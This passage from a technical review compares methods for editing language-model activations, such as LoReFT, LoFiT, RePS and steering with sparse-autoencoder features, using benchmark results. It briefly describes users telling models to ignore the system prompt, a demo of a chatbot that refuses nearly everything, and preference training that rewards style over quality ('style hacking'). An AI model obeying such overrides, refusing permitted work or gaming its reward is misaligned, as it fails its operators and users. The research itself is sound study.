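LoReFT did best on commonsense reasoning. LLaMA 7B, trained with LoReFT on about 170,000 examples, averaged 80.2 per cent over eight multiple-choice benchmarks, compared with 74.7 with LoRA and 78.1 with DoRA, a later variant of LoRA. LoReFT also led on LLaMA 13B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, though it beat DoRA by only 1.4 points on Llama 3 8B. About half of its lead over DoRA on LLaMA 7B came from a single benchmark, HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most likely ending for a passage.

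LoReFT did worse than LoRA on arithmetic. LLaMA 7B averaged 42.6 per cent over four sets of word problems with LoReFT and 46.9 per cent with LoRA. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems that take several steps, it scored 26.0 per cent with LoReFT and 37.5 per cent with LoRA. The researchers suggest that LoReFT did worse because the tasks are harder and the answers are long, since the model writes out its reasoning first. An edit to the prompt's hidden states has less influence as the text grows.

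The length of the answers can't be the whole explanation, because LoReFT did better than LoRA when the researchers trained Llama 2 7B to follow instructions, which also calls for long answers. The LoReFT model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model in 85.6 per cent of comparisons judged by GPT-4, compared with 81.5 per cent for LoRA and 80.9 per cent for full fine-tuning. Poorly chosen settings are also an unlikely explanation, since the researchers selected LoReFT's settings using held-out GSM8K problems.

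Many of the baseline scores come from earlier papers, so training conditions sometimes differed between methods. LoReFT made six passes through the commonsense data, twice as many as DoRA. A rerun with three passes still gave 79.5 per cent on LLaMA 7B, so the extra training accounts for little of the lead. On arithmetic, however, cutting the passes from twelve to three lowered LoReFT's average from 42.6 to 39.3. *ReFT* also says that a considerable part of the literature tunes its settings on the test questions, which may have favoured the baselines whose scores were copied.

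Other groups that trained all the methods themselves found ReFT less impressive. Yin and colleagues used at most 500 examples per task, and ReFT's average was 1.3 to 6.6 points below LoRA's in all five of their comparisons. Lai, Fraser and Titov (2025), in *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning*, used 200 examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, ReFT scored slightly lower than LoRA on every measure. On Qwen 2.5 7B, it scored higher on knowledge questions, 47.7 to 46.2 per cent, and clearly lower on the rest. These tests used far less data than the commonsense experiment and partly different tasks, so they don't refute the original result, but they make it hard to claim that LoReFT is generally the better way to fine-tune.

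### Training offsets for a few attention heads

The evidence is stronger that training an edit beats computing it by subtraction. LoFiT makes the same kind of edit as inference-time intervention, the method of Li and colleagues that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads. But it learns both which heads to shift and how far:

1. Give every head a trainable vector that scales each component of its output up or down, and train all these vectors on the task, with a penalty that keeps most of them small.
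2. Keep the heads whose scaling vectors have grown largest, usually 3 to 10 per cent of all heads, and discard the scaling.
3. Train one offset vector for each remaining head, which the program adds to that head's output at every token.

Yin and colleagues compared LoFiT with inference-time intervention on TruthfulQA and two reasoning benchmarks, one about family relationships and one about the consequences of made-up facts. The training sets had between 134 and 326 examples. Llama 2 7B averaged 37 per cent across the three benchmarks without edits, 45 per cent with inference-time intervention, and 74 per cent with LoFiT.

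Most of that gain came from training the offsets, and little from choosing better heads. Training offsets for the heads that Li and colleagues' probes select gave an average of 72.5 per cent, while training them for randomly chosen heads still gave 68.8 per cent.

LoFiT was about as accurate as other trained methods but used far fewer parameters. The table gives average scores for Llama 2 7B, including those of RED, which trains a scaling vector and an offset for the hidden states at each layer.

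| Method | Trained parameters | Truthfulness and reasoning | Commonsense and arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoFiT | 12 thousand | 74.1 | 60.7 |
| RED | 262 thousand | 74.5 | 62.4 |
| ReFT | 2.10 million | 70.5 | 60.5 |
| LoRA | 4.19 million | 72.6 | 62.0 |

LoFiT's parameter count leaves out the scaling vectors from step 1. With those included, LoFiT trains about 3 per cent as many parameters as LoRA. Yin and colleagues suggest that LoRA and RED do better in the last column because those tasks draw on a wide range of stored knowledge, which takes more changes to bring out.

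Lai and colleagues merge LoFiT's steps into one. Their method, JoLA, changes the output z of each head to

(1 + g₁m) ⊙ z + g₂a

where m is a trained scaling vector, a is a trained offset and ⊙ means multiplying component by component. The gates g₁ and g₂ are numbers between 0 and 1. A penalty on open gates pushes most of them to exactly 0 during training, which leaves those heads unedited. The method thus settles which heads to edit, and whether to scale or shift them, while it learns the edits.

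With 200 training examples, JoLA raised Llama 3.1 8B's score to 70.6 per cent on commonsense reasoning, compared with 66.6 for LoRA, and to 47.0 per cent on knowledge questions, compared with 42.1. It also beat LoRA on selected tasks with Llama models of 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters. Few other tests in this field use a model as large as 70 billion parameters.

Some of these scores probably measure whether the model has learned the answer format. WinoGrande offers two options per question, so guessing would score 50 per cent. The untrained 1-billion-parameter model scored 2.5, LoRA raised it to 29.1, and JoLA raised it to 49.3, which is no better than guessing. Lai and colleagues also average the results over five hyperparameter settings, which favours methods that work acceptably under any setting over those that need careful tuning. In their experiments LoFiT lowered Llama's score on knowledge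 questions from 40.0 to 27.8 per cent. Yin and colleagues had found LoFiT competitive with LoRA, so these rankings evidently depend a lot on who sets up the comparison.

### Training a vector to express a concept

The methods so far are trained on tasks with right answers. A developer may instead want the model to include a concept in whatever it writes, which is closer to what steering vectors usually do. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this and a trained method, rank-1 ReFT (ReFT-r1), which learns a single direction w used both to detect and to produce the concept.

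For each token in a training text, the method computes a detection score, which is the projection of the hidden state onto w with negative values set to zero. It averages the k highest scores in the text and adds w, multiplied by that average, to every hidden state. If k is 2 and five tokens score 0, 3, 0.5, 5 and 0, the average is 4 and the edit adds 4w. Training then minimises

(prediction loss on the text with the edit in place) + λ × (sum of the scores outside the top k)

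The first term rewards a direction that makes the model write about the concept. The second penalises detection scores on the remaining tokens (0.5 in the example). After training, a developer can skip the detection step and steer by adding αw like any other steering vector. In the benchmark, ReFT-r1 steered better than difference in means but not as well as a prompt.

In *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) thought the training objective was partly to blame. Developers train chat models to prefer some answers over others, whereas ReFT-r1 is trained only to make a given text more probable. An earlier method, BiPO, trained steering vectors on preferences but measured each answer's probability relative to the unedited model. This keeps the steered model close to its usual behaviour, which is a drawback when the aim is unusual behaviour, such as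 mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge in an answer about programming.

Their alternative, reference-free preference steering or RePS, uses pairs of answers to the same instruction, an ordinary answer y and an answer y_c that includes the concept. With the vector added, the method computes

Δ = β × (average log-probability per token of y_c) − (average log-probability per token of y)

and training pushes Δ up. The weight β is at least 1 and grows with how improbable the unedited model finds y_c compared with y, so the most unnatural answers count for most. A second term does the reverse. It removes from each hidden state whatever points along the steering direction and trains the model to prefer y in that condition. One vector thus learns both to promote the concept and to suppress it.

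RePS also draws the steering strength at random during training. Earlier researchers trained a vector at one strength and varied the strength only afterwards. Wu, Yu and colleagues found that random strengths made training more stable, and they also used random strengths for the competing objectives.

The training set had 72 pairs per concept. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on the presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, difference in means scored 0.32, a vector trained with the ordinary prediction loss scored 0.79, one trained with RePS scored 0.89, and a prompt scored 1.08. All three vector methods add αw to the hidden state, so they differ only in how the researchers found w.

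This comparison is somewhat unfair to difference in means. Its score comes from the earlier benchmark, where the positive and negative examples answered different instructions, so subtracting them didn't cancel the topic.

On the larger Gemma 3 models, RePS was only slightly better than the ordinary loss. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a vector trained with RePS scored 1.27, compared with 1.23 for one trained with the ordinary loss and 1.55 for a prompt. RePS beat prompting in one comparison, at layer 10 of Gemma 2 2B, where it scored 0.76 and prompting scored 0.70.

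More flexible edits did worse as the models grew. On Gemma 2 2B, LoRA and LoReFT trained with RePS matched or beat the single vector. On the 27-billion-parameter model, LoRA scored 0.98 and LoReFT only 0.44. The researchers call the LoReFT result an almost catastrophic failure and say a wider search over settings might improve both scores. The input-dependent part of LoReFT, which helped a lot in arithmetic, evidently isn't always an advantage.

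RePS has its clearest advantage when a user tries to override an instruction. Wu, Yu and colleagues tested this with 20 rules of the kind a system prompt might contain. Each model had to suppress a behaviour while the user's message told it to ignore the system prompt. On the 27-billion-parameter model, a system prompt scored 0.28 and a RePS vector 0.73, again on a scale from 0 to 2. Prompts failed more often in larger models, which are better at following the user's instructions, including the instruction to ignore the prompt. When the user didn't try to override the instruction, prompting was still the better way to suppress a concept.

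*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) trains the steering strength jointly with the vector, for edits applied only to the prompt's hidden states. Using this method for both promotion and suppression would require a separate strength for each.

### What "efficient" means

Papers on learned edits usually call them efficient because they have few trainable parameters. A developer may care more about how much memory and time training takes, how many examples it needs, how fast the finished model runs, or how hard it is to keep many adaptations available at once. The parameter count affects each of these very differently.

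Training fewer parameters matters least for training memory. With the usual optimizer, each trained parameter needs about 16 bytes, which is 34 megabytes in total for LoReFT on LLaMA 7B and about 0.9 gigabytes for the large LoRA baseline. But the frozen model takes up 13.5 gigabytes either way, and training also has to store intermediate results for the backward pass. Training 27 times fewer parameters therefore reduces total memory by well under a tenth.

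Training time depends more on where the edits are. To train an edit at layer 15, the gradient only has to travel back from the output to layer 15, whereas with a LoRA in every layer it has to travel back to the first. In *HEFT*, Hill (2025) trained Llama 2 7B for 20 passes over a set of yes-or-no questions. A rank-4 LoReFT at one layer took 2 hours 19 minutes and reached 83.4 per cent accuracy, while LoRA took 6 hours 52 minutes and reached 85.1 per cent.

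Hill also trained LoRA for three passes and then LoReFT for three more, which gave 85.2 per cent in 1 hour 23 minutes. Hill takes this as evidence that the two methods reinforce each other. But the study has no run with three passes of LoRA alone, so those three passes may have been enough without LoReFT. The gain over 20 passes of LoRA is about four questions out of 3,270.

Learned edits also need little data, although LoRA can also learn something from small datasets. Yin and colleagues found that LoFiT outperformed LoRA with 100 examples or fewer and performed about as well with 300 to 1,000. In an informal demonstration, *ReFT* used five examples and 30 seconds of training to make a Llama 2 chat model imitate a chatbot that refuses nearly everything.

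The speed of the finished model depends on whether developers can fold the edit into the weights. They can do this with LoRA and with any fixed vector added at every token, including LoFiT's offsets. They can also fold in JoLA's edits, because each head's output next passes through a weight matrix that can absorb the scaling, and the offset becomes a bias. They can't fold in LoReFT, because it acts on the residual stream, which has no weights, and treats some tokens differently from others.

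An edit that stays separate still adds very little computation. Wu (2025), in *On representation steering*, estimates that adding a vector at one layer increases the computation per generated token by about 0.0002 per cent in a typical 7-billion-parameter model. LoReFT adds no computation during generation, because it edits only the prompt's hidden states. Wu gives the estimate to warn against treating this low overhead as a decisive advantage, since prompts add little overhead too. In a context of 4,096 tokens, a 100-token steering prompt takes up about 2.5 per cent of the memory that holds the context, and the share shrinks as the context grows.

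In practice the slowdown is much larger than the arithmetic implies, because the program has to interrupt its optimised routine to make the edit. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) measured it by running a 1.5-billion-parameter model on one graphics processor with EasySteer, a steering system built on the widely used serving software vLLM. With one short request at a time, editing a single layer cut the speed by 11 per cent, editing all 28 layers by 21 per cent, and adding three vectors at every layer by 34 per cent. With many long requests processed together, the losses were 4, 6 and 9 per cent. The relative loss should be smaller in a larger model, which does more work per layer.

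Speed depends even more on the software than on the method. In the same test with many long requests and edits at all layers, EasySteer produced 7,074 tokens per second, while pyreft, the library released with *ReFT*, produced 653.

Small edits help most when one model has to serve many adaptations. Suppose a company keeps a separate version of a 7-billion-parameter model for each of 1,000 customers. Merging a LoRA into the weights for each customer would require 13.5 terabytes of storage. Keeping the LoRAs separate reduces this to about 110 gigabytes if each is the size of the LoRA baseline in *ReFT*, but LoRA then loses its speed advantage because the program has to apply a different one to each request. A thousand LoReFT edits would take about 4 gigabytes, and a thousand single-layer steering vectors only 8 megabytes. Siddika and colleagues also rely on the small size of these edits in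 federated learning, where many devices train on their own data and send only R, W and b to a central server.

An edit with few parameters isn't necessarily easy to understand. As a test of capacity, *ReFT* trained an edit with 4,097 parameters at one layer and one token of LLaMA 7B, and the model then recited the first 2,048 tokens of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. Nobody could tell from those parameters which book the model would recite. The edit probably retrieved text that the model had largely memorised in training, since the limit with random tokens was 128.

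## The case for steering with sparse-autoencoder features

Steering vectors and trained edits are long lists of numbers, and nobody can tell what they will do by looking at them. An edit written in the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) reads more like a sentence, such as "raise the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge". Proponents argue that other people can therefore review such an edit before anyone runs it, by looking up the passages that activate the feature, deciding whether its label is fair, and checking on fresh text whether the feature is active where they would expect. Reviewers can also see when two edits overlap, because both change the same feature. A developer can add two dense vectors together too, but the sum won't show which parts reinforce each other and which cancel.

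An SAE also provides thousands of ready-made directions, many of which nobody would have thought to look for, whereas difference in means needs examples of each behaviour.

### Adding a direction or clamping a feature

The simplest way to steer with a feature is to multiply its decoder direction d_f by a strength α and add the product to the hidden state x:

x + αd_f

This is an ordinary fixed steering vector that happens to come from an SAE.

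Clamping instead sets the feature's activation to a chosen value α, whatever the input. Let z_f be the activation that the encoder computes from x. The SAE's reconstruction x̂ contains the term z_f d_f, so replacing z_f with α changes the reconstruction to

x̂ + (α − z_f)d_f

If the program passed this on to the next layer, it would lose everything the SAE had failed to reconstruct. The program can avoid the loss by adding the missing part, x − x̂, back in:

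x̂ + (α − z_f)d_f + (x − x̂) = x + (α − z_f)d_f

The reconstruction cancels, leaving the original hidden state plus a multiple of one direction, d_f. The multiple depends on the input. With the clamp at 100, the edit adds 100d_f on a token where the feature is inactive, adds 97d_f where its activation is 3, and subtracts 20d_f where its activation is 120.

Features are inactive on most tokens, so clamping one to a high value is nearly the same as adding its direction. The two operations differ more for suppression. Clamping a feature to 0 subtracts exactly z_f d_f and changes only the hidden states where the feature is active, while adding a fixed vector with a negative strength shifts every hidden state.

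The same cancellation applies to edits that involve many features. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) describes a procedure that encodes the hidden state, adds αw to the feature activations (where w is a list of changes), decodes the result and restores the error. Because the decoder is linear, the result is x + αW_dec w, where αW_dec w is a fixed vector that can be computed in advance. The SAE is then needed only to choose the edit. Not every method restores the error. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) pass the decoded state on at every layer, and they point out that each layer's approximation error carries over into the next.

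### The Golden Gate Bridge

In the best-known demonstration, from 2024, Templeton and colleagues clamped a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet to ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. The edited model, nicknamed Golden Gate Claude, was briefly famous.

Their experiments with computer code were more informative. One feature is active on bugs such as a misspelled variable name or a division by zero, but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When the researchers gave the model correct code and clamped this feature to three times its maximum, the model wrote an error message. When they gave it code with a bug and clamped the feature to minus five times its maximum, the model wrote the answer the code would have produced without the bug. Another feature is active on functions that add numbers. When the researchers clamped it to five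 times its maximum, the model answered that a function multiplying 1 by 2 returns 3, and explained that the function computes a sum.

The researchers had labelled these features by the text that activates them, and then raised them in text where they were inactive. The labels still described the effects, which is evidence that the model uses the features as the labels suggest. But the researchers chose features with straightforward meanings and showed individual examples rather than success rates. Some settings are also far outside the range the SAE was trained on. For example, an SAE's activations are never negative, so its training doesn't define what a setting of minus five times the maximum should mean.

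A much narrower test provided early quantitative support. Makelov (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Match Supervised Features for Model Steering on the IOI Task*, edited a model that had to work out which of two people in a sentence was receiving something. Edits made with the best SAE features were almost as good as edits made with features learned from labels for that task.

### Choosing a vector by its effects

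A single feature's decoder direction often steers poorly, and AxBench found that SAE features did worse than simple baselines. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (Chalnev, Siu and Conmy, 2024) gives an example that may explain part of the problem. One feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on the month in dates such as "1st of January". Adding its decoder direction makes the model write the digits of years, which often follow months in text. Someone who had read only the label "months" might not expect this effect.

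Their method, SAE-targeted steering or SAE-TS, therefore picks a vector by what it does to the text:

1. Add a vector to the hidden states at layer 12, generate some text, and run the model on that text again to record the SAE's activations.
2. Subtract each feature's average activation on text from the unedited model. The differences y are the vector's effects.
3. Repeat this for 50,000 vectors, and fit a linear map ŷ = xM + b that predicts the effects of any vector x.
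4. To promote feature j, combine the column M_j of the map with a correction:

s = M_j/‖M_j‖ − Mb/‖Mb‖

The first term is the direction with the greatest predicted effect on feature j per unit of length. The second term moves away from the effects in b, which the map predicts for every vector.

Nothing in the first term explicitly avoids side effects. Chalnev and colleagues also tried solving for a vector that would move feature j without changing the others, but this method did much worse. They think the training data already account for side effects. They had scaled each of the 50,000 vectors until it worsened the model's predictions by a fixed amount, so a vector that disturbed many features got a low strength and had only a small effect on any one of them.

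They tested the method on nine topics, including weddings, London and anger. GPT-4o-mini rated short continuations of "I think" for topic and coherence. The score is the product of the two ratings, each scaled from 0 to 1. The table gives the average over the topics, with each method at its best strength.

| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder direction | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Difference in means | 0.22 | 0.25 |
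| SAE-TS | 0.36 | 0.34 |

On the larger model, difference in means beat SAE-TS on four of the nine topics. Both models were base versions without chat training. The coherence part of the score may also be too high for SAE-TS, because the correction term makes the model use more proper nouns, and Chalnev and colleagues suspect that the rater wrongly counts these as a sign of coherence.

SAE-TS adds a dense vector, so "raise feature j" describes the edit's predicted effect on the model's writing rather than the vector itself. For most purposes, that is probably the more useful description.

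### Combining many features

Other methods start from examples of a behaviour and use the SAE to find what distinguishes them. Most run the model on positive and negative examples, score each feature by how much its activations differ between the two sets, and keep the k highest-scoring features. They then add up the kept features' decoder directions, each weighted by its average activation, with a minus sign for features that belong to the negative examples. If all features were kept and the SAE were perfect, the result would be close to an ordinary difference in means, so any benefit must come from leaving features out.

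Feature-guided activation addition, from 2025, combines this recipe with SAE-TS. As *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) explains, it contrasts examples to identify the features that matter for a task, and uses a learned map from vectors to their effects on features to determine how to move those features.

SAE-SSV, also from 2025, chooses features by their F-statistic and adds a step that trains the final vector with labelled examples, according to *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026). The F-statistic compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. For two groups of equal size, it rises with the square of d′, the measure of separation that Hundia and colleagues used to choose layers.

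Liu and colleagues question whether the highest-scoring features are the right ones. Their tests covered four scoring rules and three tasks: making text more positive, making it less toxic, and controlling what a model does when a prompt contradicts its stored knowledge. Raising k from 100 to 1,500 helped at first, but the gains soon levelled off or reversed. They also tried keeping the top 50 features and drawing another 50 at random from those ranked 51 to 150, and some of the resulting sets did better than the top 100.

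They attribute this to feature splitting. When a concept is split across several features, one may score high and another low, even though both would steer equally well. Their method, neighbour-integrated selection, goes down the ranking and adds each feature along with those from a larger pool whose decoder directions are most similar to it, until it has k features in total. Less similar neighbours get lower weights.

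The gains are small but fairly consistent. On Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, the method improved results in all 24 combinations of model, scoring rule and task, by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points. On Gemma 3 12B it improved results in 11 of 12. The largest gain was in detoxifying Llama 2 7B, where the success rate rose from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent. Contrastive activation addition, the dense counterpart, reached 67.9 per cent on that task, but it did better than every SAE method at handling conflicting knowledge in Gemma 2 2B.

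Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, let the amounts depend on the input. They train SAEs on the query vectors of attention heads and average the activations over examples of each behaviour, which gives a prototype c for each one. For a new input with activations z, they define the probability of the target behaviour T as

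P_T = exp(−‖z − c_T‖²) ÷ (sum of exp(−‖z − c_k‖²) over all behaviours k)

and change z step by step to increase log P_T. This looks quite different from subtracting averages, but with two behaviours the gradient works out as

2(1 − P_T)(c_T − c_other)

Each step follows the difference between the two behaviours' means, measured in SAE features, and the steps shrink as the input approaches the target. The method edits queries because changing them disturbed later layers ten to a hundred times less than changing the residual stream.

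### Choosing the output language

Language is a good test case because success is easy to check. An automatic classifier can tell German from Polish, so a language model isn't needed to judge how much a text is "about" something.

*LangFIR* (Wong, Sajjad and Siddique, 2026) finds a language's features using only about 100 sentences in that language. It starts with the features that are active on all of these sentences. Most of them respond to things like punctuation and are active in every language, so the method also runs the model on strings of random tokens, which belong to no language, and discards every feature that is consistently active on those. In Llama 3.1 8B this usually left fewer than five features per language. One typically dominated, and steering with it alone worked almost as well as steering with the full set. Skipping the random-token step cut accuracy by a factor of about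 18.

They also checked that the model uses these features. Removing a language's two strongest directions from the hidden states made the model worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected the others. English had only a few weak features, and removing them did almost nothing, perhaps because these models entangle English with general concepts.

The main test asked the model to translate English sentences into "a target language" without naming it, so the edit had to supply the language. The table shows the percentage of outputs in the correct language, averaged over twelve languages and three datasets.

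| Method | Gemma 3 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.1 | 6.1 | 3.0 |
| LangFIR | 62.2 | 72.2 | 61.3 |
| Difference in means | 53.5 | 85.3 | 74.2 |
| Prompt that names the language | 82.4 | 94.0 | 95.2 |

Wong and colleagues report an average of 67.7 per cent for LangFIR on Llama, but this omits the combinations of language and dataset where LangFIR never succeeded. Counting those as zero lowers the average to 61.3 per cent. They prefer a score that multiplies accuracy by translation quality. On that score, LangFIR is ahead of difference in means on both Gemma models and slightly behind on Llama, 21.7 to 22.2. Naming the language in the prompt is clearly best on all three models.

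The prompt did worse in a second test, where the model had to read an English passage and answer questions about it in another language. It scored 10.8 on a measure of word overlap with the correct answer, compared with 19.4 for LangFIR and 18.9 for difference in means. The prompted models nearly always answered in English. All three models were base models, though, and chat models are much better at following instructions.

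Success rates also varied widely around the average of about 60 per cent. On one dataset, LangFIR got Llama to write Spanish, French and German every time. It got Llama to write Dutch 24 per cent of the time on that dataset, 1 per cent on the second and never on the third. The researchers suggest that the quality of the SAEs is one reason. They also tuned the layer and strength on only four of the twelve languages, not including Dutch.

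Most public SAEs were trained mainly on English text. *Multilingual Steering by Design* compares SAEs trained on 21 languages with otherwise identical ones trained on English alone. The task was harder because the prompt was in one language and the edit had to make the model write in another. In Gemma 2 9B at layer 14, the multilingual SAEs succeeded 54 per cent of the time and the English ones 52 per cent. In Llama 3.1 8B, the English SAEs produced the right language slightly more often at the two best layers, 62 to 58 per cent and 61 to 57 per cent, although the multilingual ones gave better translations. Multilingual training evidently helps with translation quality more than with the choice of language.

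Llama Scope, a public set of SAEs for the same Llama model, succeeded less than 3 per cent of the time at every layer. The paper attributes this to English-heavy training data and the design of the SAEs. The data can't be the whole reason, since the English-only SAEs worked. Wong and colleagues found their language features in Llama Scope, so the dictionary doesn't lack them. They used only a handful of features, whereas the failed edit changed every feature whose average differed between languages. When Wong and colleagues tried a similarly broad edit with Llama Scope, it succeeded only about 9 per cent of the time. The same kind of edit reached 81 per cent on Gemma 3 4B, so a short list of features isn't always necessary.

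The multilingual study also proposes a way to choose the layer before steering. At each layer, it computes one difference-in-means vector per language and measures the share of the variation among these vectors that lies along a single shared direction. If all the vectors point the same way, the share is 1 and the layer barely distinguishes languages. The method selects layers where the share crosses one half, on the theory that steering needs both structure common to the languages and a distinction between them. In Gemma 2 9B, it selected layers 14 and 23. Layer 14 gave the best compromise between accuracy and quality among the five layers tested, but steering at layer 23 produced the right language only 24 per cent of the time.

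### What people can learn from the list of features

A feature-based edit gives an exact list of what the program added, and anyone with the same SAE can rebuild the vector from it. Shorter lists are easier to read. LangFIR's have a few entries, while those of Liu and colleagues have 100 or more, and at 1,500 features the list is over half as long as the 2,304-number hidden state it is meant to explain.

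The record doesn't show how features interfere with each other. If the directions of two features have a cosine similarity of 0.3, adding 97 units of one also moves the hidden state about 29 units along the other. The encoder also uses its own direction for each feature, separate from the one added to the hidden state, so encoding the edited state again may not return the value the feature was clamped to.

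The words in the record are feature labels, which can be puzzling. Liu and colleagues list the five features that one scoring rule ranked highest for making Gemma 2 2B less toxic. The fourth is about anger and the fifth about vulgar sexual language, but the first three are about creativity in art and design, differing values in relationships, and medical test results. Perhaps these three do something relevant that their labels miss, or perhaps the scoring rule ranked them highly by accident. The list at least lets someone ask which it is, which a dense vector would not.

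Even a sensible label describes only a feature's strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge, so its name gives a false sense of security. This matters more when clamping the feature to zero than when clamping it to ten times its maximum, because suppression also affects all the weak activations.

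People may not always be able to predict the output from the record. They could have guessed the general effects of the bridge and German features, but they would probably have been wrong about the month feature. A reader told that an edit raised Llama's Dutch features would have expected Dutch output. The SAE-TS and LangFIR experiments scored the model's output without having anyone predict it from the features beforehand.

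Steering with features is difficult partly because a feature describes one layer, while the output depends on what all the later layers do with it. Kaneko and colleagues try to make this easier to trace by training the features at each layer to predict the features at the next. In eight models with between 124 million and about 2 billion parameters, features matched more closely between neighbouring layers than they did with other sparse methods. They caution that features that match well across layers are not necessarily understandable to people.

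## The case for using interpretable features to guide fine-tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning changes millions of weights at once, and nobody can tell from the new weights what the model has learned. The model may also have learned something the developer never intended, such as flattering users. Some researchers therefore think interpretability helps most during training. A developer can have training adjust labelled features, so that people can read afterwards which ones changed, or can find the features behind an unwanted change and stop training from strengthening them.

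This kind of method might produce a better model, a more readable record of what the model learned, or both. Crediting the features with any improvement requires comparing the method with plain LoRA on the same data and with a version that uses random directions instead of the features.

### Letting training choose the features

Preference optimisation trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Alignment*, did this without changing the model's weights. They trained a one-layer network that uses the hidden state x at each token to compute how much to change each SAE feature. They call the method feature steering with reinforcement learning (FSRL), although the network learns from a fixed set of answer pairs rather than by trial and error.

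The network first computes one number per feature, u = W_a x + b_a, and then shrinks each number towards zero by a learned threshold τ:

v = sign(u) × max(|u| − τ, 0)

With a threshold of 1, outputs of 3, 0.4 and −2 become 2, 0 and −1, so the first feature goes up, the second stays the same and the third goes down. The program adds v to the SAE's activations, sets any negative results to zero, decodes the resulting activations and adds back the reconstruction error.

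Training minimises

−log σ(β × (average log-probability per token of the preferred answer) − β × (average log-probability per token of the rejected answer) − γ)

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable than the rejected one, and γ sets the margin to aim for. A penalty on the size of v keeps most features unchanged.

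The data came from UltraFeedback, a public set of rated answers, and the models were the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The table gives the preference loss, accuracy on the GSM8K word problems, and how often a language model judged the answers better than a reference model's.

| Model | Preference loss | GSM8K (%) | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, unchanged | 6.99 | 53.5 | 8.5 |
| 2B, full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 4.4 | – |
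| 2B, FSRL | 2.58 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
| 9B, unchanged | 6.09 | 75.7 | 34.7 |
| 9B, full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 77.8 | – |
| 9B, FSRL | 2.46 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

FSRL met the training objective but damaged the models so badly that it is clearly unusable for adapting them in this form. One sample answer, about Broadway actors, runs its words together without spaces. Ferrao and colleagues present the method as a diagnostic tool. It also isn't especially small, since W_a for the 2B model has about 65,000 rows and 2,304 columns, or roughly 150 million trained numbers. One pass over the data took 50 minutes and 52 gigabytes of memory, compared with 105 minutes and 93 gigabytes for full fine-tuning.

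The results are more interesting as a diagnosis. The researchers had a language model sort the feature labels into categories, including "alignment" (ethics, safety, honesty) and "style" (punctuation, lists, markup). In the 2B model, FSRL raised the share of active features that concerned style by 155 per cent and cut the share that concerned alignment by 44 per cent. Switching off its changes to the 11,143 alignment features raised the loss only slightly, from 2.58 to 2.63, while switching off its changes to the 15,391 style features raised it to 5.12. Per feature, style mattered about 37 times as much as alignment in the 2B model and 5.5 times as much in the 9B model.

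Ferrao and colleagues conclude that preference training rewards presentation as a stand-in for quality, which they call style hacking. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from models that no longer write coherent text. Changing punctuation features may be the easiest way to shift token probabilities from a single layer, and full fine-tuning on the same data might rely on something else. The categories are also rough. In a sample of 300 labels for the 2B model, a human checker agreed with only 27 of the 49 that the language model that assigned them had called alignment-related.

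They then used the diagnosis to change the training, excluding the style features. A new 9B run scored 18.6 per cent on GSM8K, up from zero, and its win rate rose from 0.2 to 5.6 per cent. The 2B model became more truthful on TruthfulQA, rising from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent, but even worse at arithmetic. The diagnosis therefore led to a somewhat less broken 9B model. A run that instead excluded an equal number of randomly chosen features would show whether it mattered that these were style features.

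An earlier version of FSRL suggests that the damage to arithmetic isn't inevitable. It reached nearly the same loss on the 2B model, 2.60, and still solved 44 per cent of the GSM8K problems. But it was harder to interpret, because it changed 360 features per token, compared with 95 in the final version, and used an SAE whose features had no published labels. The two versions differ in too many ways to say why the final one lost its arithmetic ability.

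Ferrao and colleagues compare FSRL with full fine-tuning and with fixed steering vectors, the best of which reduced the 2B model's loss only to 5.39. Neither comparison tests whether SAE features are better than random directions, or whether a LoRA of similar size would do as well. The features did clearly add a record of how the model was steered.

### Starting LoRA from SAE features

A gentler way to use features is to start ordinary training from them and then let it go where it likes. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*, did this to teach models to refuse harmful requests. LoRA adds BA to a weight matrix, so the columns of B are the directions in which it can move that matrix's output. Their method, SAILS, fills B with directions taken from an SAE:

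1. Run the model on safe and unsafe answers and select the features whose average activation differs most.
2. Collect those features' decoder directions and use PCA to reduce them to a few main ones.
3. Turn these into 16 perpendicular unit vectors, scale them by 0.1 and use them as the initial columns of B.

Training then proceeds as usual on about 11,500 safe answers to hostile prompts, mixed with some ordinary instructions. The table shows the percentage of test answers that a language model judged safe. The first row is the base model, and the last is the developer's chat version.

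| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 52.8 | 57.6 | 62.0 |
| Safety prompt | 88.0 | 94.2 | 90.6 |
| LoRA | 87.6 | 92.4 | 92.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 89.2 | 92.2 | 92.8 |
| SAILS | 96.8 | 99.6 | 99.2 |
| Official chat model | 94.6 | 98.2 | 97.8 |

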